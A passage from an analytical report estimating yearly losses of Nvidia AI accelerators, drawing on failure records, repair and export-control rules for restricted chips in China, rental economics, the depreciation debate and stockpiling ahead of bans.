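The figure isn't a strict upper limit either, because a job log misses chips that fail in idle or spare servers. The same method gives a result two thirds lower for the later run, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU and memory faults caused 30% of them, which works out at 3.2% of GPUs a year. Adding all the faults on the bus that links GPUs and other devices raises this to 5.1%, although some of those came from storage drives. Meta credits part of the improvement to fixing specific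 faults and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs, so the failure rate reflects how an operator runs its cluster more than how long an H100 lasts.

Some reported rates are even higher. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions one to two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the language model BLOOM, which would be 14–27% a year. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of these failures needed vendor repair. Neither figure is a count of chips that were beyond repair, but IBM's experience shows how much a cluster can depend on vendor repairs, which Chinese owners of restricted chips can't take for granted.

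### The one-to-three-year lifespan

Shilov's article mainly covered a claim that data-centre GPUs last one or two years, and three at most, at the 60–70% utilisation typical of cloud companies. The claim came from an unnamed "principal generative AI architect" at Google's parent company, quoted in a post by the anonymous investor Tech Fund. Shilov could not verify the speaker but thought the claim had merit because chips that draw 700 watts or more are under considerable stress.

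In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to what looked like a transcript from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer analysts' questions. He argued that such interviews reward confident answers, and that someone who knew Google's actual failure rates would probably have cited them.

Delta's replacement record is a direct test of whether chips last only one to three years. If lifetimes were spread evenly over that range, about 73% of its A100s, or some 325 chips, would have failed within 895 days, but the operators replaced four. Google's chips may be worked harder than Delta's, but heavier use seems unlikely to explain an eightyfold gap.

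Evidence from other old machines supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Goedecke cites Google's statement that it runs eight-year-old accelerators of its own design at full utilisation, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. Google's statement doesn't include how many chips of the same age have failed, and Amazon could have replaced individual GPUs inside servers that it kept. The Summit supercomputer ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set.

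The longest detailed record of accelerator failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell et al., 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years and uses survival analysis, a statistical method that estimates what fraction of units is still working at each age. This method can include chips that were still working when the records ended, which a simple average of lifetimes would leave out.

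*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* identifies heat dissipation as an important influence on reliability. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and Goedecke read the survival rates for the lowest, coolest section off one of the paper's charts. More than 95% of those GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% survived in the best positions and just over 60% in the worst, an average yearly loss of at most 1.7% and about 8% respectively. Since few chips had failed by the third year, those in the worst positions must have failed much faster over the next three years, at around 14% a year. These figures leave out the hotter sections higher up, where survival was lower.

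Titan's GPUs also had a defect that a constant loss rate would not capture. Operators had to rework them three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. A failing resistor reportedly led to GPU swaps in 2017. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, 2023) used failure times for more than 30,000 Titan GPUs, at least 11,000 more than the machine could hold at once. If the extra units were replacements, operators replaced about 10% of Titan's GPUs a year, including healthy ones they may have swapped as a precaution. Titan's operators could get new boards, but a country cut off from the manufacturer might lose much of one chip generation to a similar flaw.

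### A range for yearly physical loss

For A100s and H100s in their first six years, with decent cooling and access to spare parts, a defensible estimate of physical losses is 1–5% a year, and the best single guess is about 2%. The 1% figure is slightly above the loss rates seen at Delta and among the second-hand V100s, to allow for harder use. The 5% figure counts every GPU, memory and bus fault in Meta's 32,000-GPU run as a dead chip, which surely overstates the losses. The 2% figure is consistent with three times Delta's rate and with the losses among Titan's well-cooled GPUs.

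A stock that loses a fraction p each year has a half-life of ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) years. The table adds 9% as a stress case because Titan's worst-placed GPUs in the coolest section came close to that rate.

| Yearly loss | Half-life | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 97% | 94% |
| 2% | 34 years | 94% | 89% |
| 5% | 14 years | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 7 years | 75% | 57% |

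No accelerator will run for 69 years, so the longer half-lives only describe how slowly chips fail before they start to wear out. It is not known when the A100 and H100 will reach that point. The oldest A100s turned six in 2026 and the oldest H100s are about four. Titan's record suggests that losses in badly cooled machines can climb steeply from the fourth year.

Epoch AI assumes that chips last five years on average, with half of a batch gone by then. This lifespan is too short if it counts only physical failures, because at failure rates of 1–5% a year, 77–95% of chips would still work after five years. The assumption makes more sense if it also counts working chips that owners retire for economic reasons.

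In the share equation, cutting every country's annual loss from 10% to 2% lengthens the halving time of a grandfathered stock's share from 8.2 to 8.8 months. The lower rate has a much larger effect on a country's own computing power. After six years without new chips, the country would still have 89% of its original stock, compared with 53% at a 10% annual loss.

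## Repairs, spare parts and software support for restricted chips

The estimate that about 2% of accelerators fail permanently each year assumes that owners can get spare parts. Chinese owners of restricted Nvidia chips often can't get parts from Nvidia. US law forbids repairs to smuggled chips and allows only limited repairs to lawfully delivered ones. Independent firms in Shenzhen do some of the repairs that Nvidia doesn't, and Nvidia's current software still supports the A100 and newer chips. Losing the manufacturer's help probably adds only about one percentage point to yearly losses, although nobody has published the data needed to measure the effect.

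### What a manufacturer supplies after the sale

The most valuable service is the warranty. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, gives Nvidia's normal warranty as three years, during which the company usually replaces a defective GPU. Without a warranty, the owner has to pay for a repair or lose the chip. But warranties expire everywhere, and the last H800s sold to China before the ban of 17 November 2023 would have been out of a three-year warranty by late November 2026 even without the restrictions.

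Spare parts matter for longer because the failure of one cheap component can stop a server and leave eight working accelerators idle. Many suppliers sell processors and network cards, the parts that failed most often among the second-hand V100s. The circuit board that connects the eight GPUs in a typical server is Nvidia's own design and is much harder to replace.

Manufacturers also update a chip's firmware, the low-level code stored on the device, and its driver, the program through which the rest of the computer controls it. If these updates stop, the chip calculates as fast as before, but its bugs and security holes remain. An old driver also limits what other software the owner can install. Version 13 of CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its GPUs, needs driver 580 or later, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0*.

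AI developers also use libraries of ready-made code, such as PyTorch, that build on CUDA. When a library stops supporting a chip, old programs keep working, but the owner's engineers must adapt new ones themselves. The chip gradually becomes less useful as AI software changes.

### The ban on servicing smuggled chips

The main legal obstacle to repairing a smuggled chip is General Prohibition Ten, in *Part 736* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting civilian goods with military uses. It forbids people to buy, sell, finance, transport, store, use or service an item covered by the regulations if they know someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. No licence exception overrides this ban.

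Whether a repair breaks the ban depends on whether the repairer knows the chip was exported illegally. Nvidia could hardly claim not to know this about an H100 in a Chinese data centre, because the US government blocked sales of the H100 to China before the chip launched. The ban also covers the chip's owner, so a Chinese company that knowingly runs a smuggled H100 breaks the same rule as a technician who knowingly repairs it. The US government has few ways to enforce the ban inside China, where it is legal to buy, sell and repair Nvidia GPUs.

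This ban can also cover a grandfathered chip. If the owner resells the chip to another Chinese firm without the required American licence, anyone who knows about the sale and later services the chip breaches General Prohibition Ten, even though Nvidia delivered it lawfully.

### Replacement parts for lawfully delivered chips

For lawfully delivered chips, the regulations leave some room for repair. When the controls began, the law firm ArentFox Schiff called the exceptions for the newly restricted items "next to non-existent" in ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), but repairs and software updates were among the few that remained. In July 2026 both were still available for restricted AI chips in China, under eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

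The eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets an exporter send parts without a licence to replace defective or worn ones, one for one. The original equipment must have reached its owner lawfully, and the new part may not improve its performance. The old part must be destroyed or returned. Exporters may not ship parts for a customer to store as spares, except to refill a stock that the US government had already authorised. A data centre that expects tighter rules therefore can't use this exception to stockpile parts.

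Stricter terms apply to replacing whole pieces of equipment. The exporter may charge only for transport and labour, and may not replace equipment that has worn out from normal use. The original must also have been exported under a licence or other government authorisation. The A100s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China before the controls covered them generally needed no licence, so on a literal reading of the rule their owners may not qualify for replacements.

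Much therefore depends on whether a GPU counts as a part of a server or as equipment in its own right. The regulation treats a circuit board with components mounted on it as a part, which describes a GPU module fairly well. On that reading, Nvidia could replace even a worn-out GPU in a lawfully delivered server. US officials do not seem to have published guidance on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed servicing in its FAQ on the 2022 rule, but only for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Americans need a licence to repair production equipment there even when the equipment is outside US export rules. Washington could impose an equally broad restriction on servicing AI chips but has not done so.

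The existing exception generally doesn't apply to companies on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations that need special licences, or to banned uses such as the supercomputers described earlier. The government can also withdraw the exception without notice, or make separate approval for every replacement a condition of a new export licence. Licences for H200s sold under the 2026 policy could include such a condition.

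BNN Bloomberg reported that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, which is correct for smuggled H100s but probably too broad for lawfully delivered A100s and H800s. It is not public whether Nvidia has ever used the exception for Chinese customers.

### The repair trade in China

Chinese owners of restricted chips can turn to independent repair firms. Two such firms in Shenzhen said that about a dozen small companies were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025. The two firms mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other models. Both spoke anonymously because they feared attention from US or Chinese authorities.

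One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. It repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, in a facility with a test room for 256 servers, and charged 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) per chip. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and could repair up to 200 a month, charging about 10% of the chip's original price. The two firms' prices are consistent if the chips originally cost 100,000–200,000 yuan each.

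Repair is cheap compared with buying new chips. In 2025 a server with eight H20s cost more than 1 million yuan in China, or at least 125,000 yuan per GPU. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so one H100e of new H20s cost at least 830,000 yuan, about 40 times the most the first firm charged to repair an H100. The gap is smaller for inference, where the H20's fast memory is an advantage. Still, an owner would try to repair almost any broken H100 before replacing it.

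An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that only Nvidia and its authorised partners could provide the necessary support, and that using restricted products without it was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia had an interest in saying so, because US lawmakers were proposing rules to track its chips after sale. The repair firms' growth is evidence against the claim, since customers would not keep paying for repairs that didn't work.

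The reported repair volumes can be used to check claims about how often chips break. Together the two firms could repair about 8,400 chips a year. If all dozen firms matched the larger one, which is unlikely, they could repair 72,000. At the physical loss rates of 1–5% a year estimated earlier, 10,000–50,000 of every million chips would die each year, which is fewer than 72,000. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally needs its first repair after two to five years, depending on use and maintenance. If a million chips each needed a repair that often, they would need 200,000–500,000 repairs a year, several times what a dozen such firms could do.

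Several factors could reconcile these numbers. Large cloud companies may do most of their repairs in-house, and many repairs may be minor, such as replacing a faulty fan. The sources' experience may also have been worse than average because some of the GPUs had run around the clock for years. The two to five years refers to the time until a repair, not the life of the chip.

No count of repairs in 2026 appears to be public, but a Reuters review from November 2026 suggests that demand for them will last. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company filings and found over $3 billion in Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, mainly the H100, H200 and H800 (*Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard). The total includes buildings and power systems, and some projects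 were only planned. If controls tighten, the operators face supply disruptions or costly redesigns around Chinese chips.

### How long Nvidia's software supports a chip

Software support for restricted chips has lasted much longer than their legal sales. Nvidia eventually drops its oldest GPU generations from CUDA. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA 13.0, released in mid-2025, can no longer build programs for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. Programs built with earlier versions still run on these chips, whose last driver series will get updates until June 2028.

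The V100 used in the second-hand test belongs to the Volta generation, which Breakthrough's independent reference table, *CUDA Toolkit vs Compute Capability Support*, dates to 2017. New toolkits therefore supported Volta for eight years, and driver updates will have lasted eleven. Pascal, from 2016, got one more year of each. The table applies the same intervals to the restricted chips, so its Ampere and Hopper dates are extrapolations, not Nvidia's announced plans.

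| Generation | Data-centre chips | Launched | Dropped from new CUDA toolkits | Driver updates end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | P100 | 2016 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Ampere | A100, A800 | 2020 | 2028–29 (projected) | 2031–32 (projected) |
| Hopper | H100, H800, H20, H200 | 2022 | 2030–31 (projected) | 2033–34 (projected) |

The projections may be too early. CUDA 13 still supports the Turing generation, which turned eight in 2026. NVIDIA's release notes for a newer driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, also list the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the GPUs that the driver supports in virtual machines. The H20 is not on that list, but CUDA drops chips by generation, so it should support the H20 for as long as the H100.

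Software support for a chip is timed from the launch of its generation, not from the date of purchase. If the projection holds, a company that bought an H800 in mid-2023 would get about seven years of new toolkits, and one that bought an H20 in late 2025 would get about five. Chips bought late in a generation therefore have a shorter useful life than their purchase dates suggest.

AI libraries can stop supporting a chip before Nvidia does. PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update* announced that release 2.8 would not support Maxwell and Pascal chips in its standard builds for CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, although Nvidia's toolkit could still compile for both. The developers wanted to follow Nvidia's hardware support more closely and limit file sizes. PyTorch is open-source, so a company with capable engineers can build its own version for an older chip. Large Chinese AI companies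 can do this more easily than a university with a few servers.

Losing software support is also less of a threat to restricted chips because Nvidia offers its data-centre drivers on a public download page, which lists the A100, A800, H800 and a version of the H200 among the supported GPUs. Installed software would keep running even if Nvidia stopped all updates. The software schedule therefore removes no working chips from China's stock in 2026, and it will likely first affect the A100 in about two years.

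### How much lost support adds to yearly losses

The top of the 1–5% range for physical losses counts every fault as a dead chip, so it also gives a rough upper limit on the effect of losing repairs. An owner who could make no repairs would lose about 5% of its chips a year, three percentage points more than the 2% estimate. If Chinese repair firms save as many chips as Nvidia's support would have, the extra loss is zero.

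One extra percentage point is a reasonable guess within that range, because repair is much cheaper than replacement and several firms offer it. That puts the yearly loss of restricted chips in China at about 3%. The rate is probably lower for lawfully delivered chips, if Nvidia can still supply parts, and higher for smuggled ones. The estimate could easily be off by a point or two, because there are no public data on what share of repairs succeed, how long repaired chips last or how many chips Chinese owners have thrown away.

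Losing 3% of its computing power a year instead of 2% would make a modest difference to China's stock of chips. After six years without new chips, the stock would have 83% of its original computing power left, compared with 89% at the lower rate. The effect on China's share of world compute would be negligible. If world compute grows 2.5× a year, an extra percentage point of annual loss shortens the halving time of a grandfathered share by about three days, and three extra points would shorten it by about nine.

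A defect shared by a whole generation of chips, like the one in Titan's GPUs, would do far more damage. A dozen firms, each repairing at most a few hundred chips a month, would take years to rework several hundred thousand.

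## When a working chip is no longer worth running

Physical failure probably takes 2–3% of accelerators out of service each year. Owners also switch off chips that still work, because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. This obsolescence must account for most of the 30% yearly loss assumed in models such as *GATE*. By late 2026, however, owners had retired few of Nvidia's restricted chips for this reason. Even the A100, launched in 2020, rented for several times what it cost to run.

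### Two tests for retiring a chip

The price an owner paid for a chip has no bearing on whether to keep it running, because switching it off doesn't bring the money back. Only the running cost matters: electricity, cooling, floor space, staff and repairs. If r is the value of an hour's output and c is the cost of an hour's running, the owner should keep the chip on as long as

r > c

This is the shutdown test. Market rent is a reasonable measure of r even for owners who use their own chips, since they could rent them out instead.

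The shutdown test assumes that the chip takes up nothing scarce. Many data centres have no spare power, so each old chip occupies a slot that a newer one could use. The owner then has to compare earnings per kilowatt, and should replace the old chip if

(r_old − c_old) / w_old < (r_new − c_new − p_new) / w_new

Here w is the power the chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and p_new is the price of the new chip divided by the hours it will run. This replacement test includes the new chip's price because the owner has not yet spent that money.

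A chip leaves the world's compute stock when running it costs more than it earns. If it still covers its running costs but a newer chip would earn more from the same power, its owner can replace it and sell it to someone with spare power, so it stays in the stock.

### An H100 against a B300

Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, shows how the tests work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates its rated power at 1,100 watts. Servers and networks add to that. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, equated a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300s, the rack version of the chip, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so at the same ratio of total to rated power it would need about 1.3 kilowatts.

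The fairest way to compare rents is to use one seller's prices on one day. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026), the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300 from 1 October 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the US price of a B300 server at $500,000–600,000. At the upper figure, each of the server's eight chips costs $75,000, or $1.71 an hour over five years of constant use.

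The running cost is an assumption: $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, made up of $0.10 for electricity and $0.30 for everything else.

| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Power, with server and network | 1.3 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Rent per hour | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Running cost per hour | $0.52 | $0.84 |
| Purchase cost per hour | already spent | $1.71 |
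| Margin per hour | $3.98 | $6.95 |
| Margin per kilowatt per hour | $3.06 | $3.31 |

The H100 easily passes the shutdown test because its rent is almost nine times its running cost. It narrowly fails the replacement test, but the B300's 8% advantage would hardly cover interest, idle hours and the work of swapping servers.

The rents customers pay are lower than list prices and give the B300 a larger advantage. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that transaction price for 16 October, when the median advertised rate was $3.53. For the B300, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives an index price of $7.72 at the end of October. At these prices, the H100 earns $1.71 per kilowatt and the B300 $2.46. The two prices come from different indices, so the size of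 the gap is uncertain.

The result also depends on the price of a new server. Some US listings for B300 servers are as high as $1.2 million, and at that price keeping the H100 is the better choice under either set of rents. Whether to replace an H100 is therefore a close decision, although running it is clearly better than leaving it idle.

### How fast Nvidia's chips improve

How soon a chip becomes obsolete depends on how quickly new chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released up to 2025 and fitted exponential trends to them. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth grew only 23% a year. Launch prices rose 15% a year, so computing power per dollar grew 41% a year. Among the fastest chips of each year, computing power per watt grew 55% a year.

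If rents fell as fast as computing power per dollar rose, the H100's rent would drop from $2.74 to its running cost of $0.52 in about five years. That would be in 2031, nine years after the chip's launch. At the 30% yearly gain in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, the drop would take more than six years.

These long-run trends overstate recent gains in ordinary arithmetic. The B300 came out three years after the H100 and does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, a gain of about 31% a year. Per watt of rated power, it does only 1.45 times as many, a gain of 13% a year. The trend since 2007 includes a roughly tenfold gain in 16-bit speed that Nvidia can't repeat, which came from introducing 16-bit hardware in 2016 and circuits specialised in multiplying tables of numbers in 2017.

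For work that can use 4-bit numbers, however, the H100 has fallen behind much faster. It has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, while the B300 does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, seven times the H100's 8-bit speed. The H100's usefulness therefore depends on how much precision a model needs.

### Frontier training, inference and smaller models

A common view is that chips move to less demanding work as they age. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes one or two years of training the largest models, then two years of answering users' requests in real time, then two years of work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. On this view, a chip remains valuable for years after it stops being used to train the largest models.

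The order of the steps is less certain. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that training could give the best value on H100s, while the newest linked systems ran the largest models best. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each request but spread those parts over many chips. Serving them takes a lot of memory and fast links, the two areas where new systems have improved most. Old chips are better suited to serving smaller models and to fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular task.

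Old chips can also train large models if the owner has enough of them. Going by peak 8-bit speed, about 227,000 H100s match 100,000 B300s, but the H100s would need about 295 megawatts instead of 210 and would break down more often. A developer with plenty of H100s can stay at the frontier by using more electricity and engineering effort, but one with few of them can't keep up, however efficiently it runs them.

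Better software slows a chip's decline. The research firm Alpine Macro estimated that software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch, as Ma reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* (2025). Newer chips also benefit from better software, so an old chip does more work but doesn't catch up with them.

### The accounting dispute

In November 2025, the useful life that companies assume for accelerators in their accounts became a subject of public argument. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the chip, and the yearly charge, called depreciation, lowers its reported profit. A company that spends $100 billion on chips reports a charge of $16.7 billion a year if it assumes a six-year life, and $33.3 billion if it assumes three.

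Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the large technology companies of depreciating their chips over too many years to inflate their profits. Burry argued that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia defended depreciating them over four to six years.

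Cloud companies had been lengthening their depreciation schedules. According to SiliconANGLE, Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all using six. Those decisions mostly concerned ordinary servers and came before the surge in AI spending. Among companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, CoreWeave used six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. SiliconANGLE expected the large clouds to settle on five years.

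Sceptics had a precedent in Bitcoin mining. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, while their owners depreciated them over five years. The comparison with AI chips is weaker than it looks, because the Bitcoin network issues a nearly fixed number of coins and divides them according to computing power, so each new machine takes income from the old ones. Demand for AI computing has no such limit, so an old accelerator can keep its income as the total grows.

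Mihir Kshirsagar made a more careful criticism in *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Nvidia had argued that old chips find buyers on the second-hand market. Kshirsagar replied that there were too few such buyers, that new generations arrived before the market could absorb the old ones, and that rents already showed weak demand. The H100's rent had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.50, and in December 2025 H100s rented for $2.10 and A100s for $1.35. He concluded that these rents covered operating expenses plus a small margin.

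He gave no figure for operating expenses, and the conclusion is hard to believe. If an H100 cost $1.90 an hour to run, its owner would spend $16,600 a year running it, about half the price of a new card. Spheron, which rents out chips, puts that price at $25,000–35,000 in *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). The A100 is rated at 400 watts, so on the assumptions used above it costs about $0.30 an hour to run, and even $1.35 was more than four times that.

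Kshirsagar's analysis concerned whether buying a chip is profitable, and he was right that low rents can make it unprofitable. An owner who bought an H100 expecting to rent it out for $8 an hour loses money at $2. But the chip keeps running, so it still counts toward a country's compute stock.

Kshirsagar also cited an index that rated Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, about 25 times more efficient than the older chips. Customers don't pay as if their own work gained that much. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, gives rents for 7 September 2026 of $3.28 for the H100, $4.56 for the H200 and $6.75 for the B200, so the B200 rented for about twice as much as the H100.

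### What happened to rents in 2026

Rents rose through most of 2026, contrary to expectations in late 2025. SemiAnalysis reported that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers renewed at the rate they had signed two or three years before. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later found that rents had risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January, and that the A100 had also become more expensive to rent. Every model the firm tracked rented for at least 9% more than a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule would imply.

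This is strong evidence against a two-to-three-year life, since the A100 was then six years old and the H100 four. It is weaker support for six-year schedules in general. Rents rose because companies could not get enough new chips, and a shortage can end. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals and sells price data, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so both have reasons to emphasise demand. (Burry, for his part, profits when technology shares fall.)

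Rents for old chips were rising, but they were also falling further behind rents for new ones. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology markets, tracked the difference between the rents of the B200 and the older H200. It shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 and later widened to $1.80, which he read as a sign of depreciation. The wider gap suggests that older chips would lose customers first if supply catches up with demand.

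### When the buyer can't get new chips

Export controls change the replacement test because they make the new chip either unavailable or far more expensive. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that a smuggled B300 server sold for about 22 million yuan ($3 million). US listings started at $770,000. At $3 million a server, each chip costs $8.56 an hour over five years, which cancels almost all of the B300's margin in the table. A Chinese owner who replaced an H100 with a B300 at that price would give up a profitable chip for one that barely breaks even.

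The best chips a Chinese company can buy with a US licence don't give it much reason to replace an H800 either. An H200 has better memory but the same arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the proposed relaxation of the controls would reduce the gap between the permitted chips and Nvidia's best from 23.6× to 3.54×. Even then, obsolescence inside China would depend mainly on the H200 and Chinese chips, which give companies much less reason to replace an H100 than a B300 does.

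The most quoted evidence of scarcity is the price of H200 servers. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes an offer of more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip server at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The figure comes from one person familiar with the matter. Beijing's own import limits were part of the cause, as the headline indicates.

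H200 rents outside China rose 2.6-fold between January and the autumn, so most of the tripling could come from a worldwide shortage rather than from export controls. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices at the same time is better evidence of the controls' effect. Chinese prices for B300 servers were about 2.5 to 6 times US prices, depending on the US price used.

Chinese purchase prices and rents for the older chips point in different directions. The price agency Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) collects both. Its *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* lists an H100 server at 3.4 million yuan and the highest monthly rent at 85,000 yuan. The table converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

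| H100 | China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per chip | about $64,000, with server | $25,000–35,000, card only |
| Rent per hour | about $2.20 | $2.74 |
| Months of rent needed to recover the price | 40 | 12–18 |

An H100 in China costs about twice as much to buy as one abroad but rents for less. Part of the price difference is the server, but even if the server added half to the foreign price, a buyer abroad would recover the total in no more than about 26 months. The H200 shows the same pattern. An H200 server that costs 6 million yuan and rents for 134,000 yuan a month takes 45 months to pay for itself, before running costs.

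Buyers who accept such terms probably expect old chips to keep earning money into the 2030s, or expect rents to rise. They may also want to own machines that a foreign government can't cut off. SMM warned that its 3.4 million yuan figure was a single quote, not enough to establish a market price, so the 40-month figure could be far from accurate.

A lease offer is independent evidence that chips can stay worth running for many years. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that in October 2026 a company in eastern China offered 128 H100 servers on a five-year lease, at 84,000 yuan a month each. The lease would run to 2031, when the H100 model will be nine years old. The parties had not yet signed, but the lessor had just raised its price because more customers were interested.

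Other reports describe demand for old chips. SMM's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* attributed rising rents to inference, after a leading AI app restricted its free service. A reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock through his channels, which left the H200, H100 and A100 as the best options. SMM's rental index, launched in September (SMM, 2026), also covers the H20, Huawei's Ascend 910B and even the RTX 4090, a gaming chip.

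Chips in China can sit idle despite the shortage. According to Prime's *Китайский рынок вычислительных мощностей сталкивается со структурным дисбалансом* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of Chinese reporting, an executive at a Shanghai computing company said that there was a surplus and a shortage at the same time. The chips were often of the wrong type, in the wrong place or free at the wrong time. Such idle capacity would help explain why H100s rented for less in China than abroad.

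The evidence supports a loss rate for China's compute stock close to the rate of physical failure, about 3% a year, with almost nothing added for obsolescence up to late 2026. If chips lasted only two to three years, all the legally sold H800s would have been worthless by the end of November 2026, since the last of them arrived in November 2023.

The dispute has little effect on China's share of world compute, though. If a country with 15% of the world's compute kept all its old chips while every owner elsewhere scrapped theirs after three years, its share would rise to only about 16%. With compute growing 2.5× a year, the rest of the world would lose only about 6% of its stock.

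### What cheaper or more plentiful power would change

Cheaper electricity does little to extend the time a chip is worth running, because electricity costs little compared with what a chip earns. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses $0.13 of electricity an hour. Halving the electricity price would lower its running cost from $0.52 to about $0.46 an hour and, if rents fell 29% a year, keep it worth running for about five months longer.

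Plentiful power matters more, because an owner with free slots can add new chips without retiring old ones, and can tolerate inefficient hardware. Running the equivalent of one million H100s takes about 0.9 gigawatts with B300s, 1.3 with H100s and 2.4 with A100s. An extra gigawatt or so is little for a country that adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

The difficulty is getting that power to the cabinets that hold the servers. SMM called power infrastructure a key constraint, because building grid connections takes longer than installing chips. Chinese data centres are moving from cabinets that supply 7 or 10 kilowatts to liquid-cooled ones that supply 20. On the estimates above, an eight-chip A100 server needs about 6 kilowatts, an H100 server about 10 and a B300 server about 17. An operator with 7-kilowatt cabinets therefore can't replace an A100 server with a newer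 Nvidia one until it rebuilds the power supply.

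## Buying finished chips ahead of a ban

Accelerators can run profitably for many years, so a company that expects a ban has good reason to buy more of them while it can. Chinese companies did this before the cut-offs of 2022, 2023 and 2025. Usable figures exist for 2023 and 2025, when the rush orders each time delayed the fall in China's share of world compute by perhaps one to three months. Legal sales of the A800 and H800, which lasted a year, delayed it by more than a year.

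### Why buyers rush, and how much time it buys

Without the threat of a ban, waiting usually saves money. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, computing power that costs $100 today will cost about $77 in a year. But suppose a ban would force the buyer onto the grey market at 2.5 times today's price, the low end of what Chinese buyers paid for smuggled B300 servers. If p is the chance of a ban, buying now is cheaper when

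250p + 77(1 − p) > 100

This holds for any p above about 13%. The calculation leaves out interest, which favours waiting, and the extra year of work from a chip bought early, which favours buying early. So a modest risk of a ban can be enough to make buyers order early.

Because a stockpile raises the share from which the decline starts, the share reaches each lower level later. If almost no new chips arrive, the delay is

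time bought = ln(stock with stockpile / stock without) / k

At the turnover rate of 1.02 from the worked example, doubling the stock delays the ban's effect by 0.68 years, or about eight months, and increasing it by 20% delays the effect by two months. A two-year delay would require almost eight times the original stock, because each additional eight months requires another doubling.

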